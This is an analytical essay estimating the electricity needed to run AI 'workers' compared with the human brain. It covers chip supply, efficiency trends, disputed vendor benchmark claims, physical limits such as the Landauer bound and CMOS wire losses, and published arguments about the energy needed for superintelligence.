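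Money could become a limit before either. The IEA notes that data-centre investment now exceeds what companies can pay for from their own funds, so the pace of building depends on whether lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn a return.

Power and chips probably both limit AI in 2026. Grid delays determine where and when a company can switch its chips on, though it can sometimes get around them by choosing another site or building a gas plant. The memory shortage limits how many chips exist worldwide, and a company can get around it only by outbidding other buyers. Chips therefore look like the firmer global limit until the end of 2027, though a particular project in Virginia or Dublin may well reach the grid's limit first.

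When power is short, a company can add workers by cutting the watts each one needs, for instance by replacing old chips with new ones on the same grid connection. When chips are short, saving electricity adds workers only if it also lets each chip do more. A Rubin chip with 4,340 watts reserved for it supports about 17 workers at 250 watts each, and a company with a fixed number of these chips can add workers only by running more on each chip.

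### Demand is growing faster than capacity

Epoch AI's estimate of how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips can produce gives a way to count workers from chips alone. It assumes that the chips all run Kimi K2.6, which scores close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. GPT-5 needed 0.8 to 8 million tokens for eight hours of METR's software tasks, or 28 to 278 tokens a second. If Kimi needs about as many, the chips could support:

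| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Workers at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 72–720 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 22–220 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 2–18 million |

There were 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, providing about 40% of the world's AI computing power. At 2 kilowatts each, they would draw 6.8 gigawatts. The middle row, which Epoch AI considers typical of requests from coding agents, then works out at 31 to 315 watts per worker. The 250 watts used above is towards the top of that range. The bottom row would take 380 to 3,800 watts per worker, though caching would reduce that a lot.

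Epoch AI finds that the world's inference capacity for a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year. Token use is growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers.

To estimate potential demand, Epoch AI looked at the heaviest users. Apple reportedly allows some of its software engineers $300 of tokens a day. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as people at these companies, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

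With 25,000-token requests, the chips could supply 1.5 to 30 times that amount. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, demand catches up in about five months at the low end of that range and about three years at the high end. With 128,000-token requests, the chips can already supply only an eighth of the higher estimate.

The tenfold growth is weaker evidence of a shortage than it appears, because it measures tokens that companies had enough capacity to deliver. The 3.4-fold figure applies to a fixed model size, and companies can produce many more tokens on the same chips by moving users to smaller models. Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not know the size of the models behind the growth. It expects that if the trends continue, large models will become more expensive to use, everyday users will move to smaller ones, and the large models will be used for work that justifies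 the price, such as programming. The limited supply of AI workers would then go to the employers who gain most from them.

Capacity is also unlikely to keep growing 3.4-fold a year on the electricity the IEA projects. Five years at that rate would multiply capacity by about 450. If AI's electricity use tripled over those five years and chips became 40% more efficient each year, the recent rate by Epoch AI's estimate, capacity would grow only 16-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Growth will slow sharply unless AI uses far more electricity by 2030 than the IEA expects or chips improve much faster than they have.

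## How quickly are better chips and models changing the ratio?

AI probably needs about a fifth as much electricity to do a fixed piece of work as it did a year earlier, though the evidence is consistent with a yearly gain anywhere from twofold to thirteenfold. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.4, and the rest comes from software that uses the chips more efficiently and from smaller models that match last year's large ones. If a task now takes 100 times the energy a brain would use, a fivefold yearly gain would bring it down to the brain's level in about three years. But this applies only to work AI can already do. Developers use much of the gain to run models that use more computation per task and can do harder jobs, so the ratio for the best available AI worker may fall slowly or even rise.

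The energy for a task breaks down like this:

**Joules per task = tokens per task × operations per token ÷ operations per joule**

Operations per token depend mainly on the model's size, while operations per joule depend on the chip and on how much of its rated speed the serving software can use. Gains multiply, so if chips do twice as many operations per joule and a new model needs half as many tokens, energy use falls to a quarter.

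### Chips

Hazy Research cites a 2010 study by Jonathan Koomey and colleagues, which found that computers' performance per watt doubled every year and a half from 1946 to 2009. This trend, known as Koomey's law, is a 1.6-fold improvement a year, or about 100-fold in a decade.

Supercomputers have since fallen behind it. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient machine performed 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 and 65 billion in 2023, a 15-fold gain in roughly ten years. Progress sped up for a while after 2019, as more of the leading machines used GPUs, but the latest rankings in that study showed little improvement.

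AI accelerators have done somewhat better than supercomputers. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs doubles every two years. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, fitted a trend to data-centre chips and found that the energy for a 16-bit operation fell 31% a year, which means 45% more operations per joule:

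| Chip | Year | Joules per trillion 16-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 14.1 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1.28 |
| B200 | 2024 | 0.44 |

Energy per operation fell by a factor of 11 in the first four years, when Nvidia added circuits dedicated to AI's matrix arithmetic, but only by a factor of 2.9 in the next four.

Chips also save energy by using less precise numbers. When Zheng and colleagues rated each chip at the lowest precision it supports, energy per operation fell 42% a year, a 1.7-fold yearly gain in efficiency. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that rated performance per watt rose 29-fold between 2017 and 2025, or 1.5-fold a year. Part of that gain comes from rating the newest chip, Ironwood, in 8-bit operations and the 2017 chip in 16-bit ones. Ironwood runs 16-bit operations at half its 8-bit speed,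 so the gain at constant precision is about 15-fold, or 1.4-fold a year, the same as Epoch AI's rate.

Engineers have already cut precision from 16 bits to 4, so there isn't much left to give up. Nvidia's Rubin chip can store a model's weights at about 3 bits each, but Ibarra and colleagues explain that it expands them to 8-bit numbers before multiplying. This saves memory and the energy used to move data, but not the energy used for arithmetic. Storing the weights this way would shrink Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090. Whether the model stays as accurate depends on how well engineers choose the values that the 3-bit codes stand for.

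At 1.4-fold a year, better chips alone would take nearly 14 years to bring a ratio of 100 down to 1.

### Rubin: 2, 4, 10 or 30 times better

A chip's rating leaves out its memory speed, its connections to other chips and the quality of its software. These can matter more than the rating, and they make it easy to produce very different figures for the same hardware.

Ibarra and colleagues compared a Rubin rack with the GB300, the latest version of Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, using SemiAnalysis's July 2026 benchmark results for the older rack. Rubin produced nearly twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as many near 200. Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave have advertised much larger gains:

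| Gain per megawatt | Who ran the Rubin test | Workload | Compared with | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 2 | CoreWeave | DeepSeek R1, single requests | GB300, July 2026 software | up to 100 |
| About 4 | CoreWeave | DeepSeek R1, single requests | GB300, July 2026 software | near 200 |
| 10 | CoreWeave | DeepSeek R1, single requests | GB200, 2025 software | about 150 |
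| 11 | Nvidia | Kimi K3, agent sessions | GB300 | at least 50 |
| Up to 30 | Nvidia | DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding-agent sessions | GB300 | where the gap is widest |

The top three rows use the same Rubin measurements. CoreWeave got its tenfold gain by comparing them with a GB200 rack running 2025 software, at the speed where the difference was greatest. Rubin's lead over that baseline is under threefold at low speeds, tenfold at 150 tokens a second and sixfold at around 200.

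Blackwell's early software was poor because low-level programs written for the older Hopper chips would not run on it. Engineers had to write new ones, and output rose quickly as they tuned them. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) reports that throughput per GPU doubled at some speeds in the few months after October 2025. With July 2026 software on the older Blackwell rack, Rubin's lead at 150 tokens a second is two to four times, so most of the tenfold gain disappears.

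Ibarra and colleagues think it is somewhat reasonable to compare the Rubin and Blackwell racks at a similarly early stage, since Rubin's software will improve too. But Rubin can run the programs written for Blackwell, so it started with much more mature software than Blackwell did. This comparison therefore probably overstates Rubin's improvement over Blackwell.

Rubin's lead over the GB300 depends on speed because fast answers require small batches, and Rubin's memory, which is 2.8 times as fast, helps most with those. The lead reaches 5.4-fold at 300 tokens a second, mainly because the GB300 can barely run that fast. CoreWeave describes customers who expect ten times the performance per watt, but customers who are content with 100 tokens a second and already run current software should expect about twice.

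The 30-fold figure comes from *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog. Nvidia replayed the recorded coding sessions in SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark and reported the widest gap it found. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result, which Nvidia calls a preview in its technical post. Long agent sessions suit Rubin because they need a lot of fast memory for stored context. The twofold gain comes from running DeepSeek R1 with short inputs, which suits Rubin less, so it may understate Rubin's advantage for agents.

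For another agent benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, Nvidia (2026) published enough detail to show how such a large gap arises. The last two rows follow from the others:

| Kimi K3, at least 50 tokens a second per user | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW |
| Joules per token | 27 | 2.4 |
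| Watts per request | 1,250 | 99 |

The GB300 system met the speed requirement of 50 tokens a second with only one request per GPU, which gave up nearly all the savings from batching, while Rubin handled 32 requests per GPU. The comparison also depends on the exact cut-off, because a GB300 run with many more users at 49 tokens a second would not have counted.

The power figures look inconsistent as well. Rubin's is 3,150 watts per GPU, exactly what Supermicro allows for a Rubin GPU and its share of the rack. The GB300's is 1,250 watts, less than the equivalent figure for the older GB200. If power was counted differently for the two systems, Rubin's real advantage in this test could be larger than 11-fold. MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, had verified the GB300 results but not Rubin's.

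Some headline figures also combine speed with efficiency. TechBriefly reports a 50-fold gain for the GB300 over Hopper, which is a tenfold gain in speed per user multiplied by a fivefold gain in tokens per megawatt. Only the fivefold gain lowers the energy used per task. Six months later, Koparkar put the GB300's advantage over Hopper at up to 15-fold per megawatt, using a different model and workload.

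The twofold gain is the best guide to how the power ratio is changing when nobody is waiting for the answer. The larger gains apply when an AI has to work as fast as a person. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 needed up to 278 tokens for each second of a person's work. A single instance can match that rate only at speeds where Blackwell is inefficient.

Li avoids choosing one comparison by looking at all the world's chips, and estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while their rated computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated computing power therefore delivered about 1.8 times as much agent output as a year before. If rated operations per joule also rose 1.4-fold, the energy per token for a fixed model fell about 2.5-fold. This result rests on only one year's data and assumes that power use tracks the chips' ratings.

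### The falling price of a fixed score

Developers can also make models that do the same job with fewer weights or tokens. Nobody tracks the resulting energy savings across the industry, so the best long-run evidence comes from prices.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over time. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) describes the benchmarks as covering maths, science and games of skill. The cost of a given score fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye measured cost per question, so the trend includes changes in how many tokens the models used.

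The main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, far above the reported average. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on maths.

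Other estimates vary even more:

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | Price of a given level of benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* | Cost per task at a given level of capability | about 30-fold |
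| Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence* | List price per token across the market, at constant capability | 1.7-fold |

Zhu's rate is so much lower partly because it comes from an index that covers the whole range of models on sale between January 2025 and July 2026, including expensive ones, and measures the price per token rather than per task. Roodman and Bye instead follow a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu's index did not fall from January to July 2026. It is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.1-fold to 2.4-fold.

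Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish any decline. This is weak evidence against the 13-fold figure because Zhu took the token counts from a single set of measurements in mid-2026, applied them to all earlier months, and had counts for only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. Roodman and Bye's method suits the power ratio better, since an operator with a fixed power supply can choose the most efficient model for each job.

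Task difficulty also affects the rate. *The Price of Progress* cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.2-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024.

### From prices to energy

Prices follow energy to some extent because both depend on chip time. A model that finishes a job in half the time on the same chip halves both the electricity used and the rental cost. Zheng and colleagues find that the price of a given amount of 16-bit computing speed fell about 30% a year, almost the same rate as energy per operation.

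The match is looser for a particular generation. An hour on a Rubin GPU costs its operator $3.57, against $1.84 for a GB200, according to Ibarra and colleagues. Rubin's hourly cost is thus 1.9 times as high, while its share of rack power is 1.7 times as high. At speeds up to 100 tokens a second, Rubin therefore cuts the cost per token by a factor of about 1.5, less than it cuts the energy per token.

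Profit margins are a bigger problem. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge extra until competitors match its performance. Cutting that extra charge saves no electricity. The later rate is therefore probably closer to the energy trend, though real efficiency gains may also come fastest soon after a breakthrough.

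Subsidies could also distort the trend. A commenter on their post asked how much of the decline comes from investors covering AI companies' losses. If companies sold further below cost each year, prices would fall faster than energy use.

Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported that the median Gemini text prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. The comparison does not hold answer quality constant, and Google can lower the median by sending more prompts to smaller models. But it shows that a working service can greatly reduce its electricity use per prompt within a year.

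### Intelligence per watt

*Intelligence Per Watt*, a paper by Stanford's Hazy Research group and co-authors, divides a model's accuracy by the accelerator's average power. It tested more than 20 small models on eight kinds of accelerator, using about a million standalone questions. Half came from real ChatGPT conversations, and most of the rest tested reasoning. Another language model judged the chat answers, counting one as correct if it was at least as good as a large model's answer.

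To measure progress, they paired the best small model of each year with what they considered the best local machine:

| Year | Model and hardware | Questions answered correctly | Accuracy per watt, 2023 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 1 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 2.3 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B, Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 5.3 |

The 5.3-fold gain is the product of a 3.1-fold rise in correct answers from better models and a 1.7-fold gain from hardware that draws less power.

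Accuracy per watt leaves out time, so a machine that takes twice as long to answer gets the same score. Accuracy per joule suits the power ratio better because it reflects the energy needed for each correct answer. It rose 18-fold, since the newer hardware also finished sooner. Hazy Research gives the period as both two years and 16 months, which makes the yearly gain either 4.2-fold or 8.7-fold.

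Even 4.2-fold may be too high. The Quadro card that represents 2023 has a datasheet from 2019, so the 5.9-fold hardware gain per joule covers more than five years of chip development. Spread over that time, the gain is about 1.4-fold a year, in line with the chip trend. The tests also ran one question at a time and counted only the accelerator's power, so they are weak evidence about busy data centres or agents. In reasoning tasks, the models improved much more slowly on the hardest problems.

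The same research describes a way to save energy without new chips or models. In a simulated day of 80 million questions, a system sent easy questions to small models on Apple computers and hard ones to a large model in a data centre. Perfect sorting would cut energy use by 80% compared with using the large model for everything, and sorting that was right 80% of the time would cut it by 64%. An operator can make this saving only once, but small models can handle a growing share of the questions. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU trail the leading models by a year or less.

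### What pushes energy per job up

These efficiency gains hold the task constant, but AI companies and their customers keep changing the task.

Models now generate more tokens for each request. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that answers to benchmark questions were getting longer, and hidden reasoning adds to the total. Agent work takes 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to data Koparkar cites from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

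Agents also accumulate context as they work. In the MLPerf Endpoints test sessions, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at an agent's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th, according to Nvidia. Caching offsets only part of the extra energy that longer contexts require.

The leading models are also growing, from a trillion weights in Kimi K2.6 to 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3. Models of this type use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so the energy per token need not rise 2.8-fold, but a larger model needs more chips and more memory traffic. As the tests of coding agents showed, harder jobs also lead to failed attempts, which use additional energy.

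The power ratio rises only when an agent's energy use grows faster than the human time its work replaces. If an agent uses three times as much energy on a job that would take a person three times as long, the ratio stays the same.

### Projecting a ratio of 100

Suppose an AI system uses 100 times the brain's energy today. That is higher than most of the evidence on finished work, which puts the ratio between 3 and 30, but it is a useful pessimistic start. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year and the computation for each hour of human work grows by a factor *d*:

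**Ratio after *t* years = 100 × (*d* ÷ *g*)ᵗ**

For a fixed task, *d* is 1. A twofold gain is slightly less than the estimate for better chips and serving with no improvement in models. A fivefold gain is close to the later rate of price decline, and a thirteenfold gain would follow if the whole average fall in price reflected lower energy use.

| Fixed task | Gain of 2-fold a year | 5-fold | 13-fold |
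|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 year | 50 | 20 | 7.7 |
| After 2 years | 25 | 4 | 0.6 |
| After 3 years | 12.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| After 5 years | 3.1 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Time to match the brain | 6.6 years | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |

Starting from 13, the ratio estimated from OpenAI's chips, the times shorten to 3.7 years, 1.6 years and one year.

Now let the computation behind each hour of replaced human work triple every year. Nobody has measured this rate, so the tripling is only an illustration of how much the opposing trends could matter:

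| Computation tripling each year | Gain of 2-fold a year | 5-fold | 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 year | 150 | 60 | 23 |
| After 2 years | 225 | 36 | 5.3 |
| After 3 years | 338 | 22 | 1.2 |
| After 5 years | 759 | 7.8 | 0.07 |
| Time to match the brain | never | 9 years | 3.1 years |

In the fivefold case, tripling demand delays parity with the brain by six years. In the twofold case, AI gets less efficient relative to a brain every year even though chips and software keep improving.

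The longer projections deserve little trust. A 13-fold annual gain sustained for five years would cut energy per task by a factor of about 370,000, and in Roodman and Bye's data the decline slows as more time passes after a level of performance is first reached. Chips have improved more steadily, but physics limits how far that can continue.

### Why the best worker may not get cheaper

When a new chip halves the energy per token, a developer can offer the same model for half the electricity, or a model that does twice as much computation for the same electricity. Customers with easy work prefer the first option, but companies competing to have the most capable model have good reason to choose the second.

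Zhu finds that the list price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while the average list price of the benchmarked models on sale rose about 7% a year. The decline came from new models that offered more capability for similar money. The price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year.

A chip shortage would raise the price of the most capable models further. Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's best quickly, so everyday users might lose little.

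A stronger model can use less energy on a particular job than a weaker one, even if it uses more per attempt. If a weak model succeeds once in ten attempts, and a strong one succeeds every time but uses five times as much energy per attempt, the strong model uses half as much energy per success. But developers also keep extending what AI can do, and tasks that have only just become possible tend to take a lot of energy at first.

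The number of AI workers a power supply can run depends heavily on whether newer models need more computation. At a ratio of 100, each worker draws 2 kilowatts, so a gigawatt runs 500,000 of them. If the energy needed per worker fell fivefold each year, the same gigawatt could run about 62 million workers with today's abilities after three years. If computation per hour of human work also tripled each year as models improved, it could run about 2.3 million workers with the newer models' abilities.

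## Is the brain's efficiency a limit for machines?

The brain's efficiency is probably not a limit for machines. Today's chips can't easily do the brain's work on 20 watts, but no law of physics makes that figure a minimum, and one detailed estimate suggests that ordinary chips could still become more than a hundred times as efficient. The opposite view, that the brain is nearly as efficient as any practical machine can be, depends on disputed assumptions about the energy needed to send signals along wires.

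### The least energy needed to erase a bit

Most steps in a computation lose information. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one, and an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on the temperature. At body temperature (310 kelvin), this Landauer limit is:

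**1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 310 K × ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit**

**20 W ÷ 3 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second**

A brain, or any other 20-watt machine at that temperature, can therefore erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Sandberg's maximum is more than twice as high because his paper prints the limit as 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

To calculate a minimum power for thinking from that, we would need to know how many bits thinking erases, and nobody does. Sandberg estimated this in two ways. He first used a published simulation of simplified neurons, in which each spike lost about one bit. If the brain's 10¹¹ neurons fire about once a second, they lose 10¹¹ bits a second, and erasing those takes at least 0.3 billionths of a watt. He also considered simulating the ion currents at every synapse, which takes about 10²¹ operations a second. If each operation erased seven bits, the minimum would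 be 20 watts, which is all the power the brain uses.

A range that wide can't show whether human-level AI needs more or less power than a brain. The limit is also lower in colder machines, and it doesn't apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing intermediate results. Correcting errors in a reversible computer would still use some energy.

### Wires, memory and switches

Real chips use vastly more energy than the Landauer limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected typical figures for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all computer chips. A femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules, and the last column is calculated from the others:

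| Operation | Femtojoules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 0.1–100 | 30,000 to 30 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 150 | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from external memory | 5,000 | 1.7 billion |

Batching saves so much energy because reading a 16-bit number from external memory takes about 80,000 femtojoules, more than 500 times as much as doing arithmetic with it.

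Part of the gap comes from the need to store bits reliably. A bit held at the Landauer limit would constantly flip at random, and Ho and colleagues estimate that storing one reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Much of the rest comes from wires. A wire and the material around it act as a small capacitor, which the chip has to charge to change the signal. The energy this takes rises with the wire's length and with the square of the voltage. Transistors have shrunk for decades, but the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed, so wires have accounted for a growing share of a chip's power.

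### How much room ordinary chips have left

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could become by adding up the two main uses of energy:

**Energy per operation = energy per switch × number of switches + capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²**

The estimate starts from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. If only a tenth of them switch in each operation, the minimum is 30 switches per operation. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000. Each switch needs at least one wire, between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long, running at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Drawing random values from all these ranges many times gives a spread of possible limits.

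"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule for the maximum efficiency of such chips, uncertain by a factor of about five either way. The paper divides this by 16 to convert it to 16-bit operations, because the circuit for multiplying two numbers grows with the square of their length. The result leaves room for a 207-fold improvement on the H100.

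Chips have since moved closer to the limit. The 2024 B200 performs about 2.3 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, which is still below the limit by a factor of roughly 130. If efficiency keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, as it has recently, chips would reach the limit in the late 2030s.

An ordinary chip at the estimated efficiency limit would need 0.2 watts to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. It would need about 21 watts, roughly what a brain uses, to perform 10¹⁷, the top of his range. On these estimates, such a chip could equal or beat the brain's efficiency.

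The estimate is generous in one respect, because it counts only short wires near the arithmetic circuits and leaves out data transfers to and from external memory. A chip that performed each operation a hundred times more efficiently but still fetched its weights from a separate memory would cut total energy use by much less than a hundredfold. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues exclude reversible, analogue and optical computing, and chips that compute inside their memory. Any of these could in principle exceed the limit, if engineers can make them work at scale.

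### The case that the brain is nearly optimal

Jacob Cannell was much less optimistic in the LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He argued that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical energy limit for a machine of its size that does the same computation.

His argument starts with wires, which he treats as chains of tiles, each about a nanometre long. He assumes that moving a bit across each tile uses a Landauer-scale amount of energy. This gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre for reliable signals, or 10 with low voltages and elaborate error correction. Real chips fall in that range. The same rule gives a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain's axons and dendrites.

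Cannell compares a synapse to an analogue device that multiplies with about 8-bit precision. Individual electrons or ions are noisy, so such a device needs around 100,000 of them to reach that precision. For the whole brain, this again comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts and concludes that there is little room to improve on its efficiency.

He also attributes the brain's slowness to the power that higher speeds would require. Its neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips run at billions of cycles a second. A brain-like machine with the same efficiency would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster than the brain, and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster.

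Cannell saw memory as the obstacle for GPUs. He estimated that a single GPU from 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized model but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding the model would take about 1,000 GPUs, and reading all its connections 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. But by batching, those GPUs could run about 1,000 copies of the model at once and share each read among them. Cannell put the total at about 1 kilowatt or less per copy, which is at most about 50 times the brain's 20 watts.

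The evidence on finished work points to 63 to 625 watts per AI worker, a little below that estimate. The agreement is partly luck, since today's models are far smaller than the brain-sized one he had in mind. He seems too optimistic in thinking that the world could run billions of such agents without dramatically increasing its power production. At 1 kilowatt each, one billion agents would use 8,760 TWh a year, almost a third of the world's electricity consumption in 2025.

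He cared about the limit because it affects how much AI could improve after matching people. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades beyond that point, or make the same gains much sooner if AI sped up the work. If the brain is nearly optimal, AI would reach human level only after using up most of the available gains, and would have less room to improve further.

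### The dispute over wires

In 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a $250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*. Most of the debate over Cannell's argument was about the tile model.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, responded in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He attributes the losses to engineers running wires at the same voltage as transistors for simplicity. A normal transistor needs around 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Since energy rises with the square of the voltage, the wires lose roughly half a million times more energy than they need to.

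Byrnes also rejects the idea that a bit is copied from tile to tile. On a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost everywhere at once, so there is nothing to copy. He thinks the tile model gives about the right energy for today's chips only by coincidence.

A commenter called spxtr then tested the rule on a real cable, following a suggestion by Ege Erdil, one of the authors of the CMOS estimate. Gietelink Oldenziel reproduces the calculation in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). A 100-metre coaxial cable carrying 1 watt of signal loses 0.906 watts as heat and could in theory transmit 160 billion bits a second:

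**0.906 W ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits per second × 100,000 mm) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per mm**

That is less than 1/150 of the 10 femtojoules that the tile model gives for its most efficient wires. The example shows that the loss is not a basic property of sending a bit through metal. It doesn't show that chips could do as well, because coaxial cable is far too thick for a chip and Cannell had presented his rule as one for nanoscale wires. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, now considers the tile model "likely invalid", though he describes himself as a layman.

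Cannell may still be right for some time about the chips that companies actually make. Byrnes describes several ways to run wires at lower voltages, including tiny voltage converters and mechanical switches, but he doesn't particularly expect any of them soon.

Cannell cites a model of physical limits in which a GPU at the end of conventional scaling would be only about three times as efficient as one from 2021. The energy for a 16-bit operation fell 2.9-fold between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024, and chips are still improving. Some of that gain may come from better circuit design, which his figure excludes, but a threefold improvement now looks too low as a forecast.

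Efficient parts also don't guarantee an efficient machine. One commenter on the award post points out that a person may need several minutes to multiply two long numbers, a rate below 0.008 operations a second. At 20 watts, that is at least 2,500 joules for one multiplication. An H100 uses less than a trillionth of a joule. Cannell accepts that the brain is inefficient at arithmetic and limits his claim to abilities that mattered in evolution, such as vision. Much office work falls somewhere between arithmetic and vision, and machines may be able to do it much more efficiently than the brain.

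### Paying a thousand times the brain's energy

Even if Cannell were right about the physics, AI would not have to match the brain's efficiency to be worth running. A machine drawing 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power, would need only $2 of electricity an hour at the industrial price Ho and colleagues use.

The chips would cost more than the electricity. Twenty kilowatts can power about 29 H100s. At the $30,000 each that Ho and colleagues quote, the chips would cost about $20 an hour spread over five years. An employer might pay that for an AI that did a good engineer's work, but not for one that replaced a minimum-wage worker.

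But all the electricity that data centres used in 2025 would power fewer than 3 million such workers. Falling short of the brain's efficiency would therefore do little to prevent the first human-level AI from being built, but it would greatly limit how many copies could run soon afterwards.

### Does energy rule out superintelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, make a much stronger claim than Cannell's. They argue that a machine significantly more intelligent than people would need far more energy than any industrial country can supply, so it is very unlikely to appear with present computing technology. They calculate its power as:

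**Power = 12 W per brain × AI's inefficiency compared with a brain × number of brains to match × margin of superiority**

They base their estimate of the inefficiency on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and each second of brain activity took over eight hours to simulate. Scaling up to a human brain gives 2.7 gigawatts, before correcting for the simulation running 30,000 times slower than real time. With that correction, they put the inefficiency at 2.7 × 10¹³. The figure calculated from their own inputs is about four times lower, but an error of that size doesn't change the conclusion.

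The estimate includes the brains of all 8 billion people, on the grounds that human achievements come from groups. It uses a margin of three because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States.

Nearly all of this comes from the inefficiency figure, which measures what it takes to copy a brain's biology. Stiefel and Coggan agree that an AI need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must do the same amount of computation. They allow that leaving out biological detail might cut the power needed by a factor of a thousand, which would bring it to 320 gigawatts for one brain's worth of intelligence.

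Measurements of present systems contradict that premise for the work they can do. An AI worker that finishes software or office tasks uses 63 to 625 watts, at least 500 million times less than 320 gigawatts. Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to put their own values into the equation, and doing so with 250 watts per worker gives a very different picture:

| Inefficiency based on | Brains to match | Power, with a margin of three |
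|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain simulation, as published | 8 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |
| Blue Brain simulation, as published | 1 | 970 terawatts |
| 250 watts per AI worker | 8 billion | 6 terawatts |
| 250 watts per AI worker | 10,000 | 7.5 megawatts |

Six terawatts is still nearly twice the world's average electricity use, so outdoing all of humanity at once would be a huge undertaking. But outdoing the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI companies would take less power than many existing data centres use.

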